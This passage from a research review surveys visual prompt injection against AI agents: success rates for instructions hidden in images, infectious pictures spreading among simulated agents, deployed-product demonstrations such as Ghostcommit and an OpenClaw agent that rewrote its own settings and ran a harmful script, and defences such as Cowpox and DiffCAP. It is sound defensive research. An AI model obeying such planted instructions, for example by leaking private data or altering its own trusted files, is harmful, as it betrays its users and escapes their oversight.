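| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser-use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser-use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline figures, up to 51% for computer-use agents and up to 100% for browser-use agents, are the highest values on any one site. Because the browser-use agents could read the planted instructions in the pages' HTML, the code from which a browser draws a page, as well as on the screen, the 100% figure doesn't measure visual prompt injection alone. The computer-use agents worked from screenshots, so their figures are better evidence about images.

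Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rates for the computer-use agents to Anthropic's training and additional protections. This explanation fits the shopping, travel and news sites but not Messenger, where Sonnet 3.7 completed planted tasks more often as a computer-use agent than as a browser-use agent. The two kinds of agent also faced different cases, so the table cannot show how much the protections helped.

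As in *AgentHijack*, agents sometimes attempted the planted task much more often than they completed it. On the BBC copy, GPT-4o attempted it in 94.7% of cases and completed it in 49.1%. Some agents completed only part of a task, such as uploading a file without then deleting it. The completion rate excludes these cases, though the upload alone could expose private data.

An instruction worked much better when it resembled what the user had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task 96.7% of the time when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% of the time when the user asked it to summarise them. An employee who only asks about the infographic's figures is making a request closer to summarising. But if the employee asks the office agent to send those figures to a colleague, a line in the picture that requests another email would look like part of the same task.

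The setting also affected how often the agents recognised the attacks. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised about two-thirds of those on the Booking.com and BBC copies, where a pop-up made an unusual request. On the email site, both Claude models recognised fewer than 16%, perhaps because requests are normal in an email. Infographics seldom ask readers to do anything, so a planted request in one might be easier to recognise. All of these models are now several generations old.

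### Commercial models that attackers can only query

Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including three that the attacker could reach only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on its developer's servers. Each of their 100 cases paired an image of a document with a user's question about it. The attacker could only add one line of text to the image.

In one test, the model had a tool that it was supposed to call only if the user's request explicitly required it. The attack succeeded if the model called that tool with exactly the details the attacker wanted. In the other test, the model's standing instructions included invented personal information and an instruction to keep it private. The attack succeeded if a chosen detail appeared in the reply. The table compares a plainly worded instruction with the result of the automated search.

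| Model | Tool call, plain instruction | Tool call, after search | Private detail, plain instruction | Private detail, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 0% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 0% | 99% |

A developer who tested only plain instructions would have concluded that Opus 4.7 was immune. All three models were easier to get to reveal private details than to make tool calls. A tool call must be exactly correct, while a private detail counts wherever it appears in a reply. Limiting an agent's tools would not prevent it from leaking private details if the attacker can read its answers.

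The figures after the search are shares of cases, not of images. If the 1,600 attempts on a case were independent and equally likely to work, a success rate of 0.04% per attempt would compromise 47% of cases. But attempts in a search build on one another, so the wording it finds should work much more often than that. Chen and colleagues checked this by moving the wording to a different document with a different question, without searching again. It still produced the tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. Images prepared against Opus 4.7 worked in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini.

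These lower figures are closer to what a stranger who writes on a web page could achieve, because the stranger does not know what the employee will ask or which model the office agent uses, and cannot see its replies. The attack also depends on exact wording, so a paraphrase in the summary or in the request to the image generator could make it fail.

The rates may also have been higher because Chen and colleagues supplied the image as part of the user's message. The office agent would normally receive the infographic under the tool tag, which carries less authority. Chen and colleagues expect the attack to be weaker that way but did not test it.

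The tests covered whether a person might see the planted line. On Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the attack stopped working when the line's background nearly matched the page. On Gemini, it still worked in 77% of cases. A human reviewer therefore has a better chance of catching the instructions that the first two models would follow.

Adversarial perturbations rarely worked on these models. Chen and colleagues used three methods to compute patterns on openly available models, hoping the patterns would also work on a commercial one. Two methods never succeeded, and the third produced at most 10% of the tool calls. The high rates in *AgentHijack* depended on having the target model itself. Legible text transfers between models much better, probably because every developer trains models to read it.

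Chen and colleagues ran a more realistic test with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They simulated an OpenClaw agent in a public channel on the chat service Discord, where the attacker was an ordinary member. The agent's instructions repeatedly warned it not to trust messages from ordinary members. The attacker tried to make the agent overwrite one of its own settings files, which it would read as trusted instructions whenever it restarted. A typed message alone never succeeded with GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding an image to the typed message raised the success rate to 90% with GPT-5.5 and 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

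Chen and colleagues then sent one image and message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini. The agent changed its settings, and after a further message it downloaded and ran a harmful script. The changed settings would have stayed in force until someone noticed them. The researchers did not report results for the image without the deceptive message, so the test shows that an image can add to a typed attack but not what it could do alone.

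### When the picture and the interface text agree

*MobileInject* separates the effect of the image from that of the text. The phone agents it tested receive every screen as both a screenshot and a text description of the interface that lists its buttons, labels and messages. If a stranger sends the phone a message, its words can appear in both.

Wang and colleagues combined nine everyday jobs, such as answering a message or adding a calendar entry, with 12 harmful goals, which makes 108 cases. The agents worked on an emulated Android phone, and the software checked the phone's state after every action. To see whether two matching copies of an instruction do more than simple repetition, they tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on four of the jobs:

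| Where the instruction appeared | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Once in the interface text | 68.8% |
| Twice in the interface text | 72.9% |
| Twice in the image | 27.8% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

Instructions in the image were less effective than instructions in the text, as the modality gap would predict, but adding the image to the text helped the attack more than repeating the text did. Four jobs with 12 goals each would give 48 cases, so the 12.5-point advantage would be about six cases, and the experiment covers only one model. Still, the OpenClaw result agrees, and in 30 of the 108 matched cases the attack failed with each copy alone but worked with both.

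Wang and colleagues suggest that the image ties the instruction to what is on the screen, while the text makes the instruction easy to act on. They base this on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what happens inside the model.

The infographic could produce a match of this kind. If the reporting agent copied a stranger's sentence into its summary, the office agent might read that sentence in both the typed summary and the picture. The two would agree only because one was made from the other, but the agreement could make the instruction more persuasive. Checking the infographic against its summary would seem to confirm the sentence.

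Across nine models, the average attack success rate was 51.1% in one agent framework, the software that connects a model to the phone, and 50.3% in another. The near-identical averages hide large differences for individual models:

| Model | MobAgent framework | M3A framework |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 83.3% | 85.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.8% | 12.0% |
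| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.1% | 54.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash was the safest of the nine models in the first framework but ranked in the middle in the second, so a developer cannot assume that a model's security rating in one product applies to another.

GLM-4.6V's 14.8% shows how a weak agent can look safe. In the M3A framework, an automated judge found that the model adopted the attacker's goal in its written reasoning in 77.8% of cases. It seldom achieved that goal, but it also completed none of its users' tasks under attack.

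Under attack, agents in the two frameworks completed the user's task at average rates of 17.6% and 11.1%. These figures may overstate the disruption, because each run ended as soon as either the user's task or the attacker's goal was complete. An agent therefore could not carry out the planted action and then return to the user's task, as in the *AgentHijack* example.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Averaged over the nine models, attacks succeeded 70.4% of the time when they aimed to leak private information and 3.7% of the time when they aimed to exhaust the phone's resources.

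### Carriers that a generative model helped to make

In all of these studies, researchers added text or a computed pattern to an existing page or picture. Other researchers have used generative models to help prepare the page or picture that carries the instructions.

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) adds misleading words to photographs so that the words look like part of the scene. A language model plans the wording and a diffusion model draws it, for example on a wall or a sign. The test measured wrong answers, not actions, so it concerns false labels rather than commands. Averaged over six sets of questions, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 15.8% on the original photographs to 33.8% on the altered ones. Printing words in the centre of the picture raised it to 23.4%.

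The average combines very different tasks. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 0.2% to 7.8% on object recognition and from 47.1% to 73.4% on questions about driving scenes. The model already got nearly half of the driving questions wrong without the attack, so the attack cannot account for the full 73.4%.

ChatGPT rated how natural the added text looked on a scale from 0 to 10. The generated text scored between 4.7 and 6.1, while text in the centre of the picture scored at most 3.3. By this measure, the attack is better disguised but still far from seamless. The diffusion model it used is now old. The researchers also printed the words for four real scenes, put them in place and photographed the results, which misled the models again. This shows that the attack can work in real scenes, but four chosen scenes are not enough to estimate how often it does.

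An image generator can also supply a picture that matches the meaning of an instruction without containing its words. In *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025) present an attack called CrossInject, which uses a generated picture of the activity the instruction describes as a guide for subtly altering an ordinary photograph. The altered photograph is meant to make an agent more likely to follow an instruction it receives as text.

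They tested it on two agents, one that writes recipes and one that writes poems, each with two small models. The planted tasks were harmless, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The attack also altered the user's typed command and put the instruction in a document that the agent read, so the overall success rates say little about the image. A comparison with the image left unaltered is more useful:

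| Agent and model | Altered text only | Altered text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, Qwen2-VL | 69.0% | 97.0% |
| Recipes, Phi-3.5-vision | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Poems, Qwen2-VL | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Poems, Phi-3.5-vision | 67.3% | 90.0% |

The altered image added between 6 and 28 percentage points. Random noise in its place added almost nothing, so the content of the alteration mattered. An older attack that relied on the image alone failed in every test.

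Wang and colleagues also tried CrossInject on a small driving robot that had been avoiding a stop sign. The robot failed to avoid the sign in 4 of 10 runs with a malicious typed command alone, and in 9 of 10 with an altered sign as well. In this trial, the attacker's text replaced the user's command, which gives the attacker much more control than a stranger has over the office agent.

An altered image can also change how a model interprets what it sees without giving it a new task. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (USENIX Security, 2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues altered images in ways that people would hardly notice, so that a VLM still answered questions about the picture but with a tone or point of view the researchers chose.

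In one example, a user asks LLaVA how a fall in a share price might affect investors. The model describes a loss of confidence when given the original chart, but an opportunity to buy when given an altered chart that looks the same. In tests on open models, such images steered answers toward a point of view about as well as typed instructions did, and sometimes better. Altered images also made LLaVA answer in French or Spanish, although it did not follow typed instructions to do so.

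This kind of attack would suit an infographic because the agent's answer would still be fluent and relevant, and no unexpected email would reveal the problem. But Chen and colleagues note that it was not effective against leading commercial models, which is consistent with their own results for computed patterns.

### Demonstrations on deployed products

Security researchers have also shown that images can misdirect products that people use. The cases below are demonstrations, not observed attacks. Each shows that a particular product could fail in a particular set-up, but none provides a success rate or evidence that anyone was harmed.

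According to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*, the security firm Trail of Bits tested Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, with a picture hiding an instruction that emerged when the software shrank it for the model. The assistant then sent Google Calendar entries to an outside email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user would have seen an ordinary picture and no request for permission. The demonstration depended on both the image and a setting that approved all tool calls automatically.

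In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep described an attack it calls InkJect. *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an instruction in an apparently blank picture could make a model create an extra administrator account. An attacker could use such an account to regain access long after the picture was gone.

Ghostcommit is an attack on assistants that write and review software. Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed it on 11 July, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. They put an instruction in a PNG image and submitted the image to a project as part of a proposed change. An assistant that later followed the instruction could reveal the contents of the project's .env file, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Sood (2026), in *Researchers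 hid a prompt injection inside a PNG*, describes the image as seemingly harmless.

NSFOCUS attributes the problem to a gap in how projects review changes, not to a flaw in one program that a software update could fix. A reviewer may read every line of changed code but pay little attention to a picture that comes with it. To study review practices, the researchers examined 6,480 changes proposed in the previous 90 days across 300 of the most active public projects.

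Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the attacker also pointed to the image in AGENTS.md, a text file where projects keep standing instructions for coding assistants. This reference gave the assistant a reason to open the image and treat its contents as guidance. A reviewer who checked the file could have noticed the reference without reading the image. The infographic needs no such reference, because the employee's question already gives the office agent a reason to read it.

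## Can an instruction in an image spread through a chain of agents?

In simulations where agents sent each other picture files, a single altered picture has spread to nearly every agent in a large group. Much less is known about what happens when an agent instead passes on a description of the picture or a new picture made from it.

### Three ways to pass an image on

The office agent may not be the last system to handle the infographic. Suppose the employee asks it to share the figures with a colleague who also uses an agent. It could do this in three ways:

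- Forwarding. The office agent attaches the infographic to an email, and the colleague's agent opens the same file.
- Transcription. The office agent copies out or describes what the infographic contains, and the colleague's agent reads the text.
- Redrawing. An image generator or image editor makes a new picture, such as a slide, from the infographic or from a description of it.

Legible words and adversarial perturbations should fare differently in each case:

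| How the content travels | Legible words | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding | Survive | Survives unless resizing or compression damages it |
| Transcription | Survive if the transcript includes them | Lost, though a misled model may write down something false |
| Redrawing | Survive if the generator copies them, as current ones usually do | Very unlikely to survive |

An instruction can reach the end of a chain without multiplying. It spreads like an infection only if each agent that carries it passes it to an average of more than one new agent before losing it.

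### One altered picture among a million simulated agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, tested forwarding. They simulated groups of up to a million agents, all running the small open model LLaVA-1.5. Each agent normally kept a record of its last three chats and an album of its ten most recent pictures. In every round, the software paired the agents at random, with one asking a question and the other answering:

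1. The questioner wrote a short plan for the chat, and CLIP selected the picture in its album that best matched the plan.
2. The questioner asked about the picture and sent the picture along with the question.
3. The answerer replied and saved the picture in its own album, which pushed out the oldest picture if the album was full.

The researchers altered one picture so that CLIP would select it for almost any plan. The alteration also made both agents produce a harmful sentence the researchers had chosen in advance. The answerer saved the picture, so it would probably send the picture to another agent in a later round without further action by the attacker.

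In groups of 256 agents with varied conversations, the picture started in one agent's album. By round 16, between 88% and 92% of the agents had produced the harmful sentence at least once, and by round 24 more than 99% had. The researchers counted only exact matches with the sentence.

In the run with a million agents, almost all were infected before round 32. The caption of the paper's opening figure describes this run as starting from one agent, but the researchers started it with the picture in 1,024 albums to save computing time. By their formula, starting from one agent would have added about 14 rounds under ideal conditions for the attacker.

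In another test, the harmful sentence was a tool call in a format that software can execute. Almost all the agents produced it within 24 rounds. The tool was a placeholder, so the test doesn't show what damage the call could have done.

Gu and colleagues tested a picture with written instructions and, separately, a typed prompt, and neither infected any agents. This may partly reflect the age and size of the model, since some small models in Cheng and colleagues' tests also did not act on printed sentences that they could read. Still, *Agent Smith* shows spread only for computed patterns, not for readable text such as a sentence on an infographic.

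### When an infection dies out

Gu and colleagues describe the spread with a model borrowed from the study of infectious disease. The infection rate $\beta$ is the chance that a questioner carrying the picture infects an answerer that does not yet carry it. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round, for example because newer pictures have pushed it out of the album. If $c$ is the share of agents carrying the picture, it changes at the rate

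$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

The first term counts new infections. It includes a factor of one half because only half the agents ask questions in any round, and the picture travels only from questioner to answerer. The factor $(1-c)$ excludes answerers that already carry the picture. The second term counts recoveries.

Take 1,000 agents, of which 10 carry the picture, and let $\beta$ be 0.8. About five of the carriers ask questions in the next round, and they infect about four new agents. The outcome then depends on the recovery rate:

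| Recovery rate $\gamma$ | New carriers | Recoveries | Carriers after one round | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 13 | Settles at 75% of agents |
| 0.4 | Just under 4 | 4 | Just under 10 | Dies out slowly |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 9 | Dies out |

The infection dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. Otherwise the share of carriers settles at $1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, however few agents carried the picture at the start. Because growth is exponential, a much larger group takes only slightly longer to infect. If every exposure caused an infection and no agent recovered, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

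Smaller albums increase the recovery rate because they drop old pictures sooner. In one setting, 78% of agents produced the harmful sentence in round 16 when albums held ten pictures, compared with 54% when they held two. With albums of two, the share still passed 90%, about five rounds later than with albums of ten.

An agent can also carry the picture without misbehaving. The model has a third rate, $\alpha$, for the chance that a carrier shows symptoms in a given round. In some runs with fainter alterations, the picture kept spreading while fewer agents produced the exact sentence. Replies were often similar to the sentence instead, or had other text added. Anyone who counted only exact matches would have underestimated how many agents carried the picture.

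### How far real systems match the simulation

The picture could spread easily in the simulation because the agents shared a model, kept pictures and sent them on, and met at random.

In one test, Gu and colleagues did not give every agent the same model. Half ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran another open model, InstructBLIP. Almost all the agents still became infected, but the researchers had prepared the picture for both models. The agents also all used CLIP, which probably matters more for the spread because it selects the picture an agent sends. In a workplace, an attacker may not know which models the agents use, and computed patterns have rarely worked on commercial models that the attacker could not examine.

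The simulated agents also had to send a picture every time they started a chat. The office agent opens the infographic because an employee asks about it, and may never send it to anyone. Many agents also store their memories as text rather than pictures. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a text-based attack on a framework that loads files of standing instructions at the start of every session. An agent that accepts the attack changes its own file and then sends the attack to other agents in shared channels. The changed file stays in force until someone repairs it, whereas a picture eventually drops out of a full album, so the recovery rate could be close to zero.

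Random pairing gives every agent an equal chance of meeting every other. In a company, an agent may deal mostly with its own team, which would slow the spread between teams, or with a coordinating agent that communicates with everyone, which could speed it up. If a hundred agents open the same infographic in a shared folder, the picture reaches all of them without any agent passing it on.

Software also often changes pictures in transit. When Gu and colleagues randomly flipped, resized and compressed the picture, the share of infected agents fluctuated but still reached about 90%. They had prepared the picture to withstand these changes and had altered it more heavily than in the main tests. They did not test redrawing, which changes a picture far more than compression does.

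The simulation therefore shows that this kind of spread is possible and gives the condition for stopping it, but it does not give values of $\beta$ or $\gamma$ for a real workplace.

### Pictures that agents capture in screenshots

In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate a Windows computer through screenshots. Their attack used what they call a malicious image patch, an altered region covering about a seventh of the screen, in either the desktop background or a picture posted on social media. When the patch appeared in an agent's screenshot, it was meant to make the agent's model write a short harmful program, which the agent's software would then run.

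The researchers tested two harmful actions, one that exhausted the computer's memory and one that opened a pornographic website. Patches prepared for a range of tasks and screens also worked on new ones. They succeeded every time when the model always chose its most likely output, and 75% to 90% of the time when its output was most random. When the researchers replaced the program that identifies buttons and text on the screen, and the model again chose its most likely output, the success rate ranged from 40% to 98%.

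The agent would usually come across such a post partway through another task. Aichberger and colleagues tested this situation by asking it to summarise the latest content on a social media site. After it had opened a browser and found the site, patches on unfamiliar screens triggered the two actions 67% and 42% of the time under the more predictable setting.

They suggest that a patch could spread like a computer worm if the harmful action included liking, commenting on or sharing the post. This would be forwarding, since the platform would show the same picture to more people. Neither of the tested actions shared anything, so the study measured only whether a patch can take over an agent.

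To spread, a patch would also have to work on the models that other people's agents run. One patch worked on all three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the researchers had prepared it for, but failed on a fourth version. If most agents that see a shared post run other models, most exposures have no effect, which lowers the infection rate.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that even an attack that succeeds one time in a million could compromise hundreds of computers if hundreds of millions of people used such agents. This could happen because many agents saw the same picture, without the instruction spreading from one agent to another.

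### Defences that target the spread

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that keeps $\beta$ at or below $2\gamma$. Two later studies tried to build one in much the same simulation, with 128 agents and albums of ten pictures.

In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that a defender controls only a few of the agents. Each defended agent uses a language model to check its own chats for harmful replies. When it finds one, it makes a "cure" picture that CLIP selects slightly more readily than the infectious picture but that leads to harmless conversation. The defended agent sends the cure to other agents, which pass it on the same way they passed on the infection.

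The checker does not need to be very accurate. It judged only 84.7% of single replies correctly, but Wu and colleagues point out that a defended agent usually encounters the infectious picture several times, so it has several chances to catch it. The table shows the ranges across four versions of the attack and two ways of making the cure, with four of the 128 agents defended.

| Share of agents | No defence | Cowpox |
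|---|---|---|
| Highest share misbehaving in any round | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Misbehaving in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |
| Misbehaved at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |

Cowpox ends the outbreak, but by then most agents have misbehaved at least once. That may be acceptable if the harm is an offensive reply, but Cowpox is much less useful when an agent emails private data, which nobody can take back. With 16 defended agents, the outbreak's peak fell to about 40%.

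Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker obtained the cure and used it to prepare a new infectious picture. The second outbreak peaked much lower than the first because some agents were already protected. The researchers acknowledge that the cure can make the agents' conversations monotonous and cannot fully restore lost information, and that they tested only one environment.

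*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) describes a defense meant to remove the infectious picture before an agent can send it. Each agent first holds simulated chats with itself, playing several characters. The characters in a healthy agent choose different pictures and talk about different things, while those in an infected agent keep choosing the same picture and giving similar replies.

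To measure the variety of pictures, Ma and colleagues use entropy,

$$E = -\sum_I P(I)\log P(I),$$

where $P(I)$ is the share of simulated chats in which the agent chose picture $I$. If four chats use four different pictures, $E$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If all four use the same picture, $E$ is zero. A second score measures how much the wording of the chats varies. The method treats an agent as infected only if both scores are below limits set from healthy agents.

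The agent then has to find the picture responsible. If the simulated conversations have changed sharply since the previous round, the infection is probably new, so the agent deletes its latest picture and chat record. Otherwise, it splits the album in half and repeats the test on each half until the suspicious groups contain no more than three pictures, then deletes those groups.

In each of eight versions of the attack, at most seven of the 128 agents (5.47%) ever became infected. Four agents had carried the picture from the start. In five of the versions, no agent misbehaved, because the method removed every copy of the picture before the first real chat. With Cowpox, the infection usually reached every agent at some point in the same tests.

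The comparison is not entirely fair to Cowpox, because Ma and colleagues' method runs on every agent, while Cowpox needs only a few defended agents. Ma and colleagues' method also roughly doubles the running time. In a separate test with 1,000 agents, it removed 97.7% of the malicious pictures but kept only 80.6% of the harmless ones, so an agent that needs old charts for its work could lose some of them.

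Ma and colleagues report that the method also prevented all infections on three other models. But in that experiment, the results for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical to two decimal places, both without a defence and with Cowpox. One set may be a copying error, so the evidence that the comparison holds across models is weaker than it appears.

Both defences depend on features of this attack. Cowpox competes with a picture that CLIP selects too readily, and Ma and colleagues' method is designed to detect an agent that keeps returning to one picture. A legible instruction on an infographic to send a single email need not cause either effect.

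### When only the text moves on

Transcribing an image removes a computed pattern, but it can preserve a written command and also remove any sign that the command came from a picture. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes how this happens. An OCR program extracts the words from an image, and the software puts them into the same input as the user's typed text. If the software doesn't record where the words came from, the model can't reliably tell the two apart. Schwarz calls the general problem trust inheritance, meaning that one component accepts another's output without checking it.

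In the paper's first demonstration, the text from an image contained a request for a harmless explanation, and the model provided it without mentioning the image. In the second, the text included a token that looked like a command to change mode. The model quoted the token but did not act on it, although in some trials it began to discuss instructions where Schwarz had expected only analysis.

These demonstrations are qualitative and report no success rates. Schwarz also gave the commercial models in the study text that an OCR program would plausibly have produced, rather than images, so the demonstrations illustrate what a model may do after transcription but do not test the transcription itself. Better evidence comes from *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, where Qwen obeyed far more commands in OCR transcripts than in the original page images. That experiment ended with the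 model's reply, so it did not show whether a second agent would act on the text. Schwarz recommends labeling the words with their source as soon as the OCR program extracts them.

Research on text and audio shows what could happen further along the chain. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), a coordinating agent sent another agent to read a file. The file contained a false error message, and the agent ran the file as a program. Another attack used a web page or the soundtrack of a video to get the agents to download a harmful file and later run it. Every arrangement of agents tested was vulnerable. A soundtrack must be converted to text before a language model that can't process audio can use it, much as a picture is in transcription, but the study did not use images.

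The email worm Morris-II is an example of text that reproduces itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the experiments, which used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron in a closed test system. An email assistant stored a malicious message, later retrieved it and copied it into a new email, where another assistant could pick it up.

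Researchers followed the text through 20 such steps. It kept copying itself and carrying out its harmful task nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If every step had the same independent chance of success, 64% after 20 steps would mean about 97.8% per step, so even small losses add up over a long chain. Both models are now old, and nobody saw the worm spread through public email.

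An ordinary instruction on the infographic, such as a request to forward one message, would not reproduce itself in this way. It could cause harm once, but it would spread only if the agents that read it included it in what they sent to others, either deliberately or because they mistook it for part of the content.

### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

A limited arXiv search found no study that follows an instruction from an untrusted source, through a general-purpose image generator, to an agent that acts on it. The closest work found covers only parts of this chain, though a study of the whole chain may exist elsewhere.

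Li and colleagues tested only the image generator and did not give the finished pictures to an agent. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) tested a web agent that started with a picture the researchers had prepared. The agent's task was to describe the picture, identify any hidden text and then use the controls on the page. The office agent has no such reason to search the infographic for hidden text.

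Aichberger and colleagues used OpenAI's DALL·E to make one of the carrier images in their experiments, a desktop background. They added the harmful pattern afterwards, so the generator did not pass on an instruction.

Multiplying rates from separate studies cannot fill this gap, because the planted sentences that survive a summary are probably not typical of all planted sentences. If they survive because they read like facts about the subject, an agent may be less likely to obey them, and multiplying the rates would overestimate the danger. It could underestimate the danger if they survive because they look like important requests.

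It is also unknown whether a written instruction would survive repeated redrawing. If each new picture had an independent 90% chance of keeping the sentence, it would survive five redrawings about 59% of the time. But the chances may not be independent, because a generator that has copied the sentence once may well copy it again, and a misspelling in one picture can carry over into all the later ones.

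Researchers could test this directly by planting harmless instructions on web pages and following each one through the summary, the request, the picture and the agent's actions. To measure how much the picture changed the result, they would give some agents the typed summary instead. Other agents would receive pictures made from pages without the planted instruction, which would show how often an agent took the same action for some other reason.

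## Which defences work on the image or on the model that reads it?

Cleaning an image can remove an adversarial perturbation, but it leaves most legible words in place. In tests, steering or retraining the model that reads the image has cut the rate at which it follows written commands to almost zero. Those tests used attacks prepared in advance, which put the command in a separate block beside the picture.

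The company can't control what a stranger writes on a web page, so these defences apply when the office agent opens the infographic. Software can clean or screen the file before the model sees it, and the company can choose a model that is less likely to follow instructions in what it reads.

### Cleaning a picture with noise

Diffusion purification uses the same kind of model that draws pictures. The defender adds random noise to a suspect image and then has a diffusion model remove the noise. If $x$ is the suspect image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy version at time $t$ is

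$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha(t)$ falls from 1 towards 0, so the image fades as the noise grows. A perturbation consists of many tiny pixel changes that work together, and the noise swamps them. The diffusion model then fills in what an ordinary picture would probably look like, which doesn't include the perturbation.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation working, and too much destroys detail. An earlier method, DiffPure, adds the same amount to every image. DiffCAP, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, introduced, chooses the amount for each image:

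1. It adds a little noise.
2. CLIP's image encoder turns the result into an embedding, which DiffCAP compares with the embedding from the previous step.
3. If the two are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise. Otherwise it goes back to the first step.
4. A diffusion model removes the noise, and the VLM reads the cleaned picture.

Fu and colleagues set the threshold by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked images until the similarity scores of the two groups looked alike.

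They also prove that enough noise restores the correct label when a model is classifying pictures. Suppose the classifier gives a noisy but unattacked picture its correct label with probability at least $p_1$, and any other label with probability at most $p_2$. If the attacker's change to the picture is $\delta$, the noise is sufficient when its standard deviation relative to the picture satisfies

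$$\sigma > \frac{2\lVert\delta\rVert}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)}.$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the overall size of the change, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. The proof covers labels for noisy pictures, so it doesn't guarantee that a VLM will describe a cleaned picture correctly.

The formula also helps explain why words survive, since a larger change takes more noise to overcome. By this measure, black letters covering 1% of a white page are a change about six times as large as shifting every pixel by 4 of its 255 brightness levels, a typical limit for a perturbation. Noise strong enough to wipe out a planted sentence would also wipe out the infographic's own labels.

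The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 with perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions, and the other two rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, with DiffCAP | Attacked, with DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 | 3.1 | 120.4 | 116.9 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 68.5% |
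| Questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 37.1% | 0.0% | 28.3% | 28.9% |

DiffCAP undoes nearly all the damage to captions. But on clean TextVQA pictures, it makes the model lose almost a quarter of its correct answers, compared with about 6% on VQAv2. DiffPure did worse, scoring 20.9% on the same clean TextVQA pictures. The noise that destroys the perturbation also destroys the fine strokes of small letters. The diffusion model then fills in what is missing and may produce a plausible but wrong digit. An office agent that answers questions about figures would suffer from this kind of error.

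DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image, half the time DiffPure takes. Most of its tests measured wrong captions and answers, and none gave an agent a command to carry out.

Simpler cleaning, such as JPEG compression, can also work. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) attacked an image-editing agent built on a small Qwen model. Perturbations computed for that model made the agent adopt the attacker's plan in 94% of cases. Saving the image as a JPEG first reduced this to 4%, or to 8% when the researchers designed the perturbation to withstand compression.

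Redrawing a picture can have the same effect without anyone intending it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studied perturbations that artists add to their work to stop image editors from altering it. Reconstructing the pictures with a different kind of generative model removed much of this protection for all six methods tested. Those perturbations target image editors, not VLMs, but the result suggests that a computed pattern on a borrowed chart would seldom survive when the chart is redrawn as an infographic.

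### Deleting the words with an image editor

A defender can use an image editor to delete legible commands. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tried this on 1,000 pictures that each had a command planted in a block of text at one side. The VLM never carried out the command after the pictures were edited, and it answered the user's questions almost as well as it did with clean pictures.

Editing took about 13 seconds per picture. On clean pictures, where there was nothing to delete, it also lowered the accuracy of another model, InternVL3.5-8B, from 65.5% to 57.2%, perhaps because the editor removed or altered something else.

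The infographic would be a harder case because the editor would have to identify which of many sentences was a command and delete it without changing the rest. The editor that Li and Ye tested often altered text it should have left alone.

### Screening the words

A company can instead use OCR to extract the words and have a filter check them. The filter may be a list of suspicious phrases or a language model that judges whether the text is meant to direct the reader. Software then blocks the image, covers the words or lets the image through.

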